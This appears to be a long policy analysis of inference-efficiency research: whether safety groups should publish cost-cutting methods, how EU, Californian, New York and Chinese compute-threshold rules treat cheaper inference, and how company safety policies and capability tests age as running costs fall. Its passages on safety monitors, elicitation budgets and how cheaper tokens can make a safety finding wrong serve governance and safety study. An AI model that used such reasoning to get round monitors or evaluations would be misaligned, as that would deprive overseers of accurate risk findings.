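OpenAI hasn't said how it did this. The Information suggests it might have used quantization, reuse of the KV cache, batching, or sending easy questions to cheaper models. The Decoder gives DSpark's speed-up as 60–85%, which would cut the cost of generating text by 38–46% if cost fell in proportion to time. So two companies found roughly similar savings at about the same time. This is weak evidence that companies rediscover each other's methods, because the two methods may have nothing in common.

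OpenAI's secrecy, however, suggests that its competitors don't already have its method for cutting inference costs. In *OpenAI压缩推理成本50%，对外发动价格战、对内严守机密*, 龙 quotes a reporter from The Information who said that the company didn't even want to tell its other employees, because competitors would probably adopt the method quickly if it leaked. A company has little reason to hide something its competitors already have. OpenAI could be wrong about what they have, but it is better placed to guess than a nonprofit.

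Conjecture's post *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* rejects the argument that work hardly matters if others would soon do it anyway. It argues that markets approach efficiency only under heavy competition, so nobody should assume that someone else would have found the same thing. In a separate argument about overhangs, the post says that chain-of-thought prompting, which means asking a model to reason step by step, took a few years to become known outside a small circle around the text game AI Dungeon. Conjecture believes that this delay slowed progress drastically, and a commenter reasonably asked why it believed that. The case is also a poor guide to inference costs today, since companies now compete fiercely on price. 龙 reports that OpenAI set the price of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of its flagship models, at half that of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

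How much time a paper saves companies also depends on whether they publish their own discoveries. Suppose five companies are each working on the same problem, and each would solve it after two years on average, independently of the others and with the same chance on any given day. The first solution would then come after about five months on average. If the company that found it would publish it, a safety group that publishes today saves all five companies about five months. If all five would keep their discoveries secret, the same paper saves each of them two years on average.

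If only one of the five publishes its findings, the average wait is about 14 months. An organization's paper therefore matters less when other labs publish their findings, as DeepSeek does, than when they keep them secret, as OpenAI does. A safety organization can't assume its paper is harmless just because the field is crowded.

### The argument for withholding

In 2024, members of an online forum debated whether AI safety researchers should stop publishing AI research altogether. The argument for stopping is that far more people, with far more money, are trying to build powerful AI than are trying to make it safe, so an idea that both groups can use mostly helps the larger one. On this view, somebody has to solve safety before somebody else builds a dangerous system, and a result that speeds up both equally doesn't help.

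The proponent also rejected two common excuses for publishing, that the idea is already public and that the paper's effect would be small. In the proponent's view, a new paper can do harm by drawing attention to a public idea, and even a small push in the wrong direction does some harm.

Several critics replied that ideas that greatly improve AI are hard to come up with, and that capabilities researchers ignore most of the ideas they hear. Those researchers want to know which ideas work, and finding out takes experiments. This is a good reason not to worry when a safety researcher speculates in a blog post, but a bad defence of efficiency papers, which normally report measured speed-ups and often include code that anyone can run. One critic made an exception for a similar case, saying that someone who had found and tested a trick for using chips more efficiently should think again before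 publishing it.

Another critic argued that withholding safety research would slow safety more than it would slow capabilities. If there are more than ten capabilities researchers for every safety researcher, and both groups are equally skilled, the entire safety field could switch to capabilities and speed up AI by less than 10%. If researchers stopped publishing safety work and this made the field half as productive, the loss to safety would be much larger.

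That seems right for safety research as a whole, though the 50% was only an illustration. We can't infer much from it about efficiency. A safety field that withheld only its general efficiency methods would lose very little, because it could still use the methods that companies publish.

### The argument for openness

A forum discussion in 2025 began with the opposite worry, that AI companies keep too much of their safety research to themselves. Usually this is probably because writing a paper takes time and many results are minor, but a company might also hold back a safety technique to gain an advantage over its competitors. Other teams then waste effort repeating the work, and competitors release more capable models without the technique. The proposed remedy was for organisations such as the Frontier Model Forum to help companies share their results.

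One commenter replied that customers have little reason to reward a company for reducing catastrophic risk, because each customer bears only a tiny part of a risk that everyone shares. If so, companies gain less by hoarding that kind of research than the argument assumes. Another commenter pointed out that much of the companies' safety research is about supervising AI on tasks that people find hard to judge, which also helps build better models. The advocate of openness agreed that such cases are difficult and suggested that a trusted intermediary might decide which details companies can share.

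So the argument for openness is strong for safety techniques but barely applies to general ways to make models cheaper. Some efficiency work is clearly safety work, though. Anthropic, for instance, published a detailed account of how it made its classifiers cheap to run. A competitor that had rejected such safeguards as too expensive can now learn how to make them affordable, while the paper is much less useful to anyone who wants to run more agents.

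Anthropic's paper is the clearest example of a safety-focused organization publishing efficiency work. A much smaller example is the faster text generation that Hendrycks and his colleagues built for their adventure games. Cases of withholding are harder to find because a group that keeps a method secret usually doesn't reveal that it has one. Conjecture says it adopted an infohazard policy, a set of rules for handling information that could do harm if it spread, because its safety work might advance capabilities. Outsiders can't tell from this whether Conjecture has ever withheld a way to run models more cheaply.

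Keeping efficiency work secret can also prevent safety research from being published. Tan (2026) suspects in *Notes* that AI companies have a store of alignment research that they can never publish because it is too closely tied to their capabilities secrets. This guess is plausible because a monitor that reuses the main model's KV cache, for instance, may be hard to explain without describing how the company serves its model.

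### Two invented projects

Christiano's 2023 rule, safety progress − *X* × acceleration, can be used to compare two hypothetical projects. One is a KV cache method that makes every language model cheaper to run. The other is a cheaper monitor that flags a model's dangerous answers. The comparison counts only the effects of publishing, since each group can use its own method whether or not it publishes.

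Here, safety progress is the number of days of work that publication saves the whole safety field, and acceleration is how many days sooner powerful AI arrives as a result. Each equals how long people have the method early, multiplied by how much faster they work with it. *X* is the number of days of safety progress that would make up for one day of acceleration. The first four rows of the table are assumptions.

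| | General KV cache method | Cheaper output monitor |
|---|---|---|
| How much sooner others get the method | 200 days | 400 days |
| Speed-up of safety work | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Speed-up of AI development | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| *X* | 3 | 3 |
| Safety progress | 1 day | 2 days |
| Acceleration | 1 day | 0.2 days |
| Score | −2 | 1.4 |

The monitor has the longer lead because fewer people are looking for monitors. It also speeds up AI development slightly, assuming a tenth of its savings carry over to ordinary use of models.

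With these numbers, the second group should publish and the first should not. Changing the 200 days would not change that conclusion. If companies would have found the KV cache method after only 20 days, the score would be −0.2, and if they would have needed 2,000 days, it would be −20. If companies would soon find a method anyway, publishing it does less harm, but the benefit shrinks in the same proportion, so this can't make a harmful publication useful.

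The score is positive whenever the ratio of safety progress to acceleration is greater than *X*. This ratio is 1 for the KV cache method and 10 for the monitor, so anyone whose *X* lies between 1 and 10 reaches the same two verdicts. *Dual-useness is a ratio* recommends thinking in these terms instead of asking whether a technique belongs to alignment or to capabilities. Christiano's objection to ranking projects by their ratio doesn't apply to a yes-or-no decision about a single project, where the ratio and his rule always agree.

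An *X* below 1 is hard to justify, because if powerful AI arrives a day sooner, the safety field loses a day of work and governments lose a day to prepare. Someone who finds the overhang argument convincing might choose a lower value. For everyone else, publishing the general method is at best neutral unless cheaper inference speeds up safety work more than it speeds up AI development. A method that mainly saves memory could meet that condition, since academics lack memory more than companies do, but one that makes every token cheaper by the same factor probably doesn't.

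The monitor's score depends on how much of the method carries over to ordinary models, and would turn negative if that share were more than a third instead of a tenth. The share is probably well below a third for a probe that reads numbers the model has already computed. It could easily be higher than a third for a faster way to run any small classifier, because the same code might also run a drafter for speculative decoding.

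The stakes for one paper are fairly low in any case. Speeding up all AI development by half a percent would be a lot for a single method. If the KV cache method speeds up both safety work and AI development by only 0.05%, the safety field loses about five hours by publishing it.

### Between full release and secrecy

Groups have options between publishing everything and publishing nothing. *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions* (Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues) draws lessons for AI companies from how biology, cybersecurity and nuclear research handle dangerous information. It points out that a group can publish withheld work later but can't take back what it has published. Within days of publication, it was too late to withdraw DSpark.

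Safety organizations have good reason to consider delaying publication. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had begun to hold back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months. If companies would need 200 days to find a method themselves, a six-month delay removes about 90% of the acceleration from publishing it, and about 90% of the benefit to other safety groups. If companies would need two years, the same delay removes only a quarter of each. Delay therefore works best for methods that others are about to find anyway.

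Authors who delay publication can also lose credit, because somebody else may publish first. For a young researcher, this may matter more than anything in the table. Wasil and colleagues recommend storing findings in private repositories with a time stamp, so that authors can later prove they had the result first. But employers and universities would have to give credit for such a record, and a hiring committee can't easily judge a paper it isn't allowed to read.

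Sharing with selected groups gives other safety researchers the method at once, but it could leak. If a group shares a method with 20 organisations, and each has a 3% chance of leaking it within a year, the chance of at least one leak is about 46%. OpenAI reportedly didn't trust its own staff with its method, and a loose network of nonprofits and universities is unlikely to keep one more secure. Whoever chooses the recipients will also tend to choose people they already know. A student in a country with no safety institute would probably never get access.

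A group can also release only the part of its work that is specific to safety, which can preserve most of the value. The computation needed to run Anthropic's classifiers fell 43-fold, and design choices specific to screening contributed a factor of about 14. A paper that described only those choices would have passed on about 70% of the saving, measured on a logarithmic scale. However, outsiders couldn't fully reproduce the result. They would have to trust the company's claim about the remaining threefold saving, and they couldn't check whether the undisclosed part had weakened the monitor.

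Even if a safety organization published only the size of an efficiency gain, such as a threefold saving, competitors would learn that the gain is possible and worth looking for.

### Leaving the decision to the authors

Many people would rather judge each efficiency project separately than adopt one rule for all of them. The two hypothetical projects support this view, since a single rule would misjudge one of them. But researchers usually judge their own work, and they have a lot to gain from publishing it. The monitor's developer has a strong incentive to believe that a tenth of the method carries over to ordinary models rather than a third, and nobody else knows enough to object.

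Hendrycks and Mazeika may well have been right to leave their own faster text generation off the X-Risk Sheet, but a questionnaire like this works better when someone other than the researchers being assessed fills it in.

The risk of a harmful publication also grows when several groups find the same method and each decides separately whether to publish it. Suppose that five groups discover a method that would do more harm than good, and each has a 20% chance of wrongly concluding that it should publish. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. This is the unilateralist's curse, which Wasil and colleagues discuss in the context of releasing powerful models, where the least cautious developer can create a risk for everybody.

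One proposal is for AI companies to set up review boards with members from their safety and security teams, and to require a questionnaire about catastrophic risks before anyone publishes. This moves the decision from the researchers to their employer, which may want the publicity or may want to hide the method from competitors. A small nonprofit could ask another safety organization to review its papers instead. The reviewers would need to understand inference well enough to estimate how far a method carries over to other systems, and few safety organizations employ people who do.

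Sensible defaults would reduce the number of cases that need a reviewer. A safety organization could publish the safety-specific part of its efficiency work promptly, delay general methods by six months, and have someone outside the project decide on exceptions. The six-month figure is somewhat arbitrary, and a group could shorten the delay with little downside if it learned that competitors were close to the same method.

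## How laws based on training compute treat cheaper inference

In the EU, California and New York, whether the strictest AI rules apply to a model depends mainly on how much compute its developer used to train it. Cheaper inference doesn't change that amount. Training compute was a practical choice for lawmakers because a developer can estimate it before training starts, and because for years it predicted ability well enough to separate a handful of leading models from the rest.

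### What the laws count

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Ansari lists that threshold as in force in September 2026. The developer of such a model must test it, reduce any serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

The count covers more than the main training run. Recital 111 of the Act includes computation meant to improve the model before deployment, such as pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data. Synthetic data is training material written by a model, so the EU counts the inference that produces it as training. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain who has to comply, and an annex gives two ways to estimate the total. A developer can start from the hardware (how many chips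 ran, how fast and for how long) or from the model's architecture, which determines how many operations each token takes.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, someone who modifies another company's model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Rounding a model's parameters to 4 bits takes almost no computation, and training a small drafter for speculative decoding should take far less than a third of the original compute. A company can therefore make another company's model several times cheaper to run without taking on these duties.

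The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold. The criteria include the number of parameters, the size of the data set and the kinds of input and output, as the law firm Paul, Weiss explains in *EU Commission publishes guidelines on general purpose AI obligations*. Annex XIII of the Act also lists the number of users, and presumes a high impact on the market once a model is available to 10,000 registered business users. Running cost matters indirectly, because a cheap model attracts more customers, but it isn't a criterion.

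California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have heavier duties. New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold and takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 after agreeing to changes that brought it closer to California's law. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 also covered models distilled from a frontier model, if the computation for the distilled model cost more than $5 million. That clause targeted models that are cheap to train and run because they learned from a larger one.

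| Rule | Training-compute threshold | Status in December 2026 | Where running the model matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | In force | Synthetic data counts as training; the number of users can support a designation |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations, plus revenue for the heavier duties | In force | Only as part of training, such as reinforcement learning |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations | Takes effect in January 2027 | As in California |
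| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10²⁶ operations, for reporting to the government | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 | Nowhere |

Ansari describes the EU Act and the US order as "silent" on inference. This is accurate for what happens to a model after release, but too broad for the EU. In addition to the rule on synthetic data, the EU has a Code of Practice that details what the Act requires of the most advanced models. As Ord notes in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), the Code requires developers to account for inference compute when they assess risks. This requirement applies only to models that are already covered.

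### Strong models below the threshold

Sparse experts allow a developer to train a very large model while staying below the EU threshold. Training takes about 6 FLOP per active parameter for each token. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has 16 billion active parameters, and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* gives the amount of training data as 45 trillion tokens:

6 × 16 billion × 45 trillion ≈ 4.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

(The lower figure of 8 billion active parameters applies only to reading prompts. In training, the model has to predict the next token at every position, so every token passes through all the layers.)

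That is 43% of the EU threshold and about 4% of California's. If all 552 billion of the model's main parameters were active for every token, training on the same data would take 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is above both thresholds.

The 4.3 × 10²⁴ figure is only an estimate, and DeepSeek doesn't appear to have published a total. The estimate leaves out the part of the model that processes images, attention, and everything after pre-training, including the attempts the model generates during reinforcement learning. Ord cites a report that xAI used about as much computation for reinforcement learning as for pre-training for Grok 4. If DeepSeek did the same, the total would be 8.6 × 10²⁴. Attention might add another quarter if DeepSeek had trained the model entirely on texts of a million tokens, bringing the total to 10.8 × 10²⁴, just over the threshold. But DeepSeek did a lot of the training on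 shorter texts, so the model is probably below the threshold, though by less than the first figure suggests.

According to DeepSeek, V4.1-Flash matches the leading closed models on most benchmarks but lags behind them on scientific agent tasks that need expert knowledge. Regulators who worry about biological weapons may find that gap reassuring. It is less relevant to risks from software engineering or hacking, which depend less on expert scientific knowledge.

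The low count is accurate, because sparse experts do reduce the arithmetic. The difficulty is that a given amount of training compute now produces a better model than it did when the EU chose its threshold. Scher and colleagues cite a threefold yearly fall in the computation needed to reach a given level of capability. At that rate, the requirement would have fallen about 13-fold between August 2024, when the Act entered into force, and December 2026. A model trained with 8 × 10²³ FLOP today would match one trained with 10²⁵ FLOP in August 2024.

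### Ord's argument and the reply to it

Inference scaling creates a different gap, because it requires no extra training. A developer can keep a model below the threshold and get better results by using more compute each time it runs. Efficiency research makes this existing option affordable.

In the first version of his argument, Ord offered a rule of thumb for converting inference into training, in orders of magnitude (factors of ten):

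effective training = actual training + 0.7 × extra inference.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 10²⁴ FLOP and then uses 10,000 times as much inference. Four orders of magnitude more inference improve performance as much as 2.8 orders of magnitude more training compute, so the model performs as if it had been trained with 10^26.8, or about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. In his example, Ord rounds this kind of gain up to 10²⁷. A model trained with a tenth of the EU threshold could therefore perform like one far above it, which Ord wrote "threatens to break this entire approach".

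Even then he acknowledged that many methods of inference scaling reach a point where more computation doesn't help, but he thought developers were quickly learning to push that point further out. He also pointed out that somebody could use an enormous amount of inference on a few important tasks without using that much on every task.

By October 2025 Ord had softened the conclusion. He kept the example but wrote that inference scaling "complicates" the use of thresholds and is not necessarily a reason to abandon them. Models with a lot of training also benefit from extra inference, so the most capable systems will probably still be above the threshold. This is a good defence of thresholds as a way to find the most capable models, but it doesn't help much if the concern is that a model below the threshold might become good enough to do serious harm.

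Ruiloba Portilla tested Ord's argument in August 2026 as a fellow with MIRI's technical governance team, in a post that doesn't necessarily represent MIRI's view. The question matters to MIRI because its draft treaty relies on compute thresholds, including one of 10²³ FLOP for post-training. Ruiloba Portilla grouped public benchmark results by training compute and number of tokens used, then averaged the ten best results in each group. Models trained with more compute scored higher at any given number of tokens. To score 70% on GPQA-Diamond, a graduate-level science test, models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP needed 111,000 tokens, while those trained with 10²⁴ needed 1.6 million.

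The post describes this as 1.4 orders of magnitude of inference for each one of training, or a factor of 25, but the two token counts differ by a factor of 14, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude. Either figure gives an exchange rate close to Ord's (1 divided by 1.4 is about 0.7). The disagreement is over how far the exchange can go.

Ruiloba Portilla found a plateau in every six-month period, so a 10,000-fold increase looks unrealistic. Larger models also gained much more from extra tokens on some hard tasks. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, trained with nine times as much compute as the smaller gpt-oss-20b, gained about five times as much per extra token on a test of scientific programming. On tau2-bench, an easier test, the smaller model gained more.

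These results weaken Ord's argument without refuting it. On most of the benchmarks, models could use a growing number of tokens before their scores levelled off. The data also exclude repeated attempts with a check to pick the best, and they come mainly from science and mathematics tests. In AISI's hacking exercises, models were still improving at 50 million tokens.

Counting tokens also overstates the cost of the exchange. A model trained with a tenth of the computation might have about a third as many parameters, so each token would cost about a third as much. Using 14 to 25 times as many tokens would then cost 5 to 8 times as much. If efficiency research cuts the cost of running an unchanged model by a factor of 1.7 each year, as roughly estimated earlier, it would offset that increase in three to four years. Better training methods improve training efficiency threefold a year, which makes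 up for a tenfold difference in training compute in about two years.

By this reckoning, cheaper inference wears thresholds down more slowly than better training does, and only until the model reaches its plateau.

### When inference counts as training

Ruiloba Portilla gives more weight to Ord's other argument, that developers might improve language models through the same loop of amplification and distillation that AlphaGo Zero used. Outsiders can't tell whether the companies have made this work, but the conditions for it are in place because generating good answers keeps getting cheaper.

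The EU rule on synthetic data partly closes this gap, since it counts the computation used to generate the answers toward the new model's total. But the EU counts operations, while most inference efficiency research reduces time or memory. In the earlier example of speculative decoding, the large model processes five tokens for every 3.4 it produces. A developer who generates training data this way pays less but does nearly 50% more arithmetic with the large model, so a literal count would put the new model closer to the threshold.

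A common way of making models cheaper to run also raises their training compute. Developers increasingly train small models on far more data than would be best if they cared only about training cost. They pay for the additional training once and save on every later use. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that models are shrinking by about 42% a year relative to the size that would make the best use of their training compute. A threshold based on training compute captures this kind of efficiency, but it misses the kind that comes from compressing a KV cache.

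### Moving the threshold

The simplest fix would be to add a lower threshold. Ord suggests keeping 10²⁶ FLOP for pre-training and adding a second threshold, at perhaps 10²⁴, for models whose later training lets them benefit from long reasoning. V4.1-Flash would fall under the second one. But nearly every leading model is now trained this way, so 10²⁴ would in effect become the threshold for everyone. If an H100 runs at 40% of its peak speed and rents for $2 an hour, 10²⁴ FLOP costs about $1.4 million. Fairly small companies and some university groups could spend that much, and the law would treat them like the developers of the largest models.

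The EU Commission can change its threshold in light of better algorithms and hardware. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update the law's definitions. It isn't obvious whether either threshold should rise or fall, because one number can't both pick out the most advanced models and cover models with a fixed dangerous ability. The EU Act defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. As those models improve, that definition is a reason to raise the threshold, so that the law continues to cover only the leaders. Someone who worries about a fixed ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, would want a lower threshold, because the same ability takes less training compute every year.

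Regulators could also count a sparse model's total parameters instead of its active ones. This would put V4.1-Flash above every threshold in the table. It would also overstate the model's ability, since a sparse model is usually weaker than a conventional one of the same total size. Adjusting training compute figures to account for better algorithms, as some company policies do, would be fairer but harder to verify.

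### Triggers based on ability

A rule could instead apply to any model that performs well enough on tests of dangerous abilities. This would cover a sparse model trained with little compute as well as a small model that reasons for a long time. Ord notes that the EU could move toward such a rule under the existing Act, because the Commission may designate models based on their capabilities, while California would have to change its law.

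Unlike a compute threshold, a capability trigger requires somebody to test a model to find out whether the rule applies, and a developer doesn't know in advance which duties it will have. The result also depends on how much the tester spends on each task. If a regulator fixes the budget at $10 per task and the price of inference then halves, the same model might fall below the trigger one year and reach it the next. This is partly desirable, since what people can do with the model has changed. But a developer's old model could become regulated because somebody else improved KV caching.

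Ansari regards training-compute thresholds as a useful first filter that needs other rules alongside it. That seems right, provided the thresholds are low enough. Regulators need a filter because they have the resources to test fifty models, but not every model on the internet.

### Rules for whole companies

Another proposal is to regulate developers instead of individual models. Ord thinks this might help when a company uses inference to train a much stronger model and keeps it secret for internal use. He reads the EU's threshold as requiring oversight only once a model is on the EU market. Ansari cites a legal analysis which found that the Act does cover internal use, with only narrow exceptions, but adds that nobody has worked out what this would require when a company runs its own models.

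Internal use is also where cheaper inference could most directly speed up AI research. A rule that applied to whole companies could require them to report what their best systems can do and how much of their research those systems perform, whichever model they use. How a company split its computing power between training and inference would make little difference.

California's revenue test partly does this, but SB 53 covers a company only once it has started training a model above 10²⁶ FLOP. A company with billions in revenue and a range of efficient models, all below the threshold, would have no duties under the law. Rules for large companies also don't cover an individual who downloads an open-weight model and runs it for a long time. Of the proposed fixes, they would probably do the least to prevent misuse by individuals.

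### Duties on inference itself

Regulators could also place duties on whoever runs the model. Of Ansari's 20 mechanisms, six are for monitoring, seven for verification and seven for enforcement. Many rely on records that the big providers already keep. These providers count the tokens in each request, report separately how many the model used for reasoning and how many came from the KV cache, and limit how much each customer can use.

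Other mechanisms are further from being usable. A provider could log which experts a sparse model uses to infer what kind of work a customer is doing. This data already exists inside the system, but none of the companies Ansari examined makes it available. A cryptographic proof that a provider ran the model it says it ran needs perhaps five to ten more years of research.

The ratings depend largely on Ansari's own judgement. A second person rated seven of the 20 mechanisms and gave five of them the same rating as Ansari. A high rating means only that companies sell the underlying technology, and is weak evidence that it would withstand someone trying to cheat. Ansari finds none of the 20 adequate against a state that runs the model itself.

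Efficiency research affects a limit on inference differently depending on its unit. A limit in dollars loosens whenever prices fall. Sparse experts loosen a limit in FLOP, while speculative decoding tightens it slightly. Tokens are probably the steadiest unit, although newer models often need fewer of them for the same result.

*The Inference Gap* (Caparelli Piochi, 2026), a paper at the machine learning conference ICML, proposes less ambitious duties. Providers would have to declare the longest reasoning they allow in a single call, test for dangerous abilities at that budget, and keep records of the model's reasoning in high-risk uses. None of this needs a research breakthrough, and the EU could add it to the Code of Practice. A provider that raised its maximum budget would have to repeat the tests, so the law would cover a change in how people use a model even if the model stayed the same.

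The paper's main example is DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from early 2025 that matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1 after about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training. Caparelli Piochi presents this as a result of inference scaling, but R1 also uses sparse experts, with only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters active for each token. If all of them had been active, its training compute would have been well above the EU threshold. Long reasoning therefore only partly explains how such a strong model stayed below the threshold, and a declared reasoning budget wouldn't address the effect of sparse experts.

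The proposal also works poorly for agents, which may call a model hundreds of times for one task, because a limit on each call does little to restrict the total. Caparelli Piochi warns that the combined inference can far exceed the computation used in training, but this is true only across a great many tasks. If V4.1-Flash wrote 50 million tokens for one task, it would use about 1.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, and it would take 2.7 million such tasks to equal its estimated training compute. The total compute that one customer uses for one goal would be more useful to a regulator, and providers could estimate it from their billing records.

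For open-weight models, a developer could publish only the budgets it had tested, because it cannot control how long other people run the model. Caparelli Piochi acknowledges that the proposal also would not cover distilled models, which New York's original bill tried to cover.

### China's draft export controls

China's government has proposed export controls that don't appear to depend on training compute. On 16 October 2026 it published a draft that would add 23 AI technologies to its list of restricted and prohibited exports. The technologies concern large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing, according to the official announcement in Xinhua's *两部门就修订中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录公开征求意见* (2026). The title of DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) suggests that a model's performance ranking is one of the criteria.

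Neither the announcement nor the commerce ministry's explanation mentions model compression or faster inference. An annex lists the exact technologies, so a narrower entry on "information processing" could still include these techniques. Even then, the draft excludes technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers. DeepSeek's published cache designs and its drafter for speculative decoding would therefore remain exportable.

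How a customer runs a model matters more under these rules than under the Western ones. A Chinese company would need permission to install a restricted model on a customer's computers abroad. Selling access over the internet would not count as exporting the technology, as AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) also reports. *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (Xie and Huang, 2026), from the state news agency, reports that the ministry also exempts "lightweight" deployment on local devices. Compressing a restricted model to fit on a phone or laptop could therefore take it outside the controls, although its users would then be harder to monitor.

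## How company safety policies and model tests account for cheaper inference

AI companies test their own models for dangerous abilities and use the results to decide what precautions to take. Each test measures what a model can do within a given budget of tokens and attempts. If the model later gets cheaper to run, people can exceed that budget for the same money, and the result may understate what the model can do for them. Company policies have handled new training better than this kind of change.

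### Effective compute in the first policies

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the policy defined capability levels and the protections each required. Anthropic promised to pause if it couldn't put those protections in place before reaching the next level, so it needed a rule for how often to check.

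Anthropic promised new tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted upward for better algorithms. A developer that uses three times as much computation and trains three times as efficiently has increased its effective compute ninefold. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, set the trigger at a twofold increase, and Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, aimed for tests at every sixfold increase. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, a developer reaches the twofold trigger after about four months, the fourfold trigger after about eight and the sixfold trigger after about ten.

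Sparse experts raise effective compute because they make training more efficient. Speculative decoding only cuts the cost of running the finished model, so it leaves effective compute unchanged. The companies still expected models to improve after training. Anthropic also promised to test its models every three months, and Google DeepMind aimed to test after every three months of fine-tuning progress.

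Anthropic's policy also included a buffer, meaning that its tests were supposed to give a warning while a model was still a factor of six in effective compute below the dangerous level. An October 2024 entry on the company's page of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026) lists where it had fallen short. In one domain, the tests were not designed to establish the buffer, and Anthropic wrote that its techniques couldn't predict buffers with confidence. Some tests also lacked basic elicitation methods, such as making several attempts and keeping the best. Anthropic judged the risk from these lapses to be minimal, but cheaper tokens let people make more attempts.

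The company had also finished one round of tests three days late. It responded by lengthening the interval between tests from three months to six, so that its staff wouldn't have to rush elicitation. This is reasonable, since a careful test twice a year may well reveal more than a rushed one every quarter, but it also means that inference prices have twice as long to fall between tests.

### What triggers new tests now

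Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described itself as a "public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate protections. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and its most ambitious standards are now recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic doesn't promise to follow alone.

Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its publicly deployed models and some internal ones. Between reports, Anthropic must publish an extra analysis if it releases a model "significantly more capable" than any whose risks it has already publicly analysed. It must also publish one within 30 days of finding that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. The policy sets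 no numerical threshold for "significantly".

Therefore, neither a fall in running cost nor a new elicitation method triggers anything by itself. If someone found a way to get far better results from a released model, Anthropic could wait for its next scheduled report, which might be six months away, and would have to discuss the discovery there if it was material to the risk.

One of the policy's thresholds depends partly on cost. Anthropic will treat AI research as automated if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers "at competitive costs (i.e., within a factor of 5)", which presumably means up to five times what the staff cost. If a system could do all of that work but cost 20 times as much as the staff, a fourfold fall in cost would bring it within the threshold, with no change in what it can do. This would take between seven and ten months if costs fell 5-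 to 10-fold a year. Inference work alone could therefore push a model over what Anthropic calls a capability threshold.

Anthropic would also consider the threshold met if AI capabilities began advancing twice as fast and automated research was a plausible cause. In the policy's example, effective compute grows ninefold in a normal year, so it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year at double speed. In February 2026, under the previous policy, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for AI research, but admitted that a crossing was getting harder to rule out and that the assessment required more subjective judgements than it would like.

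OpenAI and Google DeepMind dropped their fixed multiples in 2025. OpenAI's April 2025 framework calls for new work if the company changes how it deploys a model so significantly that earlier findings no longer reasonably apply. A large price cut could arguably qualify. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework calls for another risk assessment when a later version of a model has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better. A version that gives the same answers at a fifth of the cost would probably not qualify.

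### How quickly a test result ages

Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the price of achieving a given benchmark score falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. If the fall is steady, a fixed sum buys about 2.2 to 3.2 times as much after six months (√5 to √10).

These figures overstate how quickly a test of one model becomes outdated, because much of the fall in cost comes from newer and smaller models, which need their own tests. For an unchanged model, the earlier rough estimate was that efficiency research might cut running costs 1.7-fold a year. Equally powerful hardware also gets about 30% cheaper each year, which raises the total reduction to 1.7/0.7, or roughly 2.5-fold.

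| Time since the test | What a fixed sum buys across all models | What it buys from the tested model | Added score for the tested model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.5 to 1.8 times as much | 1.3 times as much | 2 points |
| 6 months | 2.2 to 3.2 times | 1.6 times | 4 points |
| 1 year | 5 to 10 times | 2.5 times | 7 points |
| 3 years | 125 to 1,000 times | 15 times | 21 points |

The last column assumes that each tenfold increase in tokens adds 18 points, as in AISI's cyber example, and that the gains continue. A company that tests a model every six months will usually miss only a few points, which is probably less than the test's error. The three-year figures matter for open-weight models, which people can keep using indefinitely because the developer can't withdraw them.

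Ord cites an estimate that a tenfold increase in inference can improve results as much as a 3- to 10-fold increase in pre-training. By that conversion, a user on a fixed budget gains as much from a model becoming 2.5 times cheaper to run as from a 1.5- to 2.5-fold increase in pre-training. The old sixfold buffer would have covered a year of such gains.

Improvements in elicitation are harder to plan for because they don't follow a steady trend. New ways of organising an agent's work might not raise test scores at all for a year, then raise them by 20 points in a week.

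### When cheaper inference undermines a safety finding

If a model's score has levelled off, a lower price doesn't change the finding. On HealthBench, for example, no price cut would much change the score for a single attempt. But the tester has to make sure that the model has reached its limit and isn't just stuck on a bad plan, since a different method could make the score rise again.

A safety finding can also be wrong from the start because the test budget was too small. The time horizon of the best models AISI tested grew about sevenfold when the budget rose from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million. The smaller budget costs only about 50 cents at AISI's prices. Nobody planning a serious crime would stop there, so a finding based on that budget could be wrong even if prices never fell. As Ord notes, someone who steals a model to get help with a chemical or biological weapon needs good results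 on only a few tasks.

Price matters most when the high cost of an attack is the reason for calling a model safe. Suppose a company finds that an attack would take $100,000 of tokens, and concludes that criminal groups with $20,000 to spend can't afford it. They could afford it after a fivefold fall in cost, which would take about 21 months if costs fell 2.5-fold a year.

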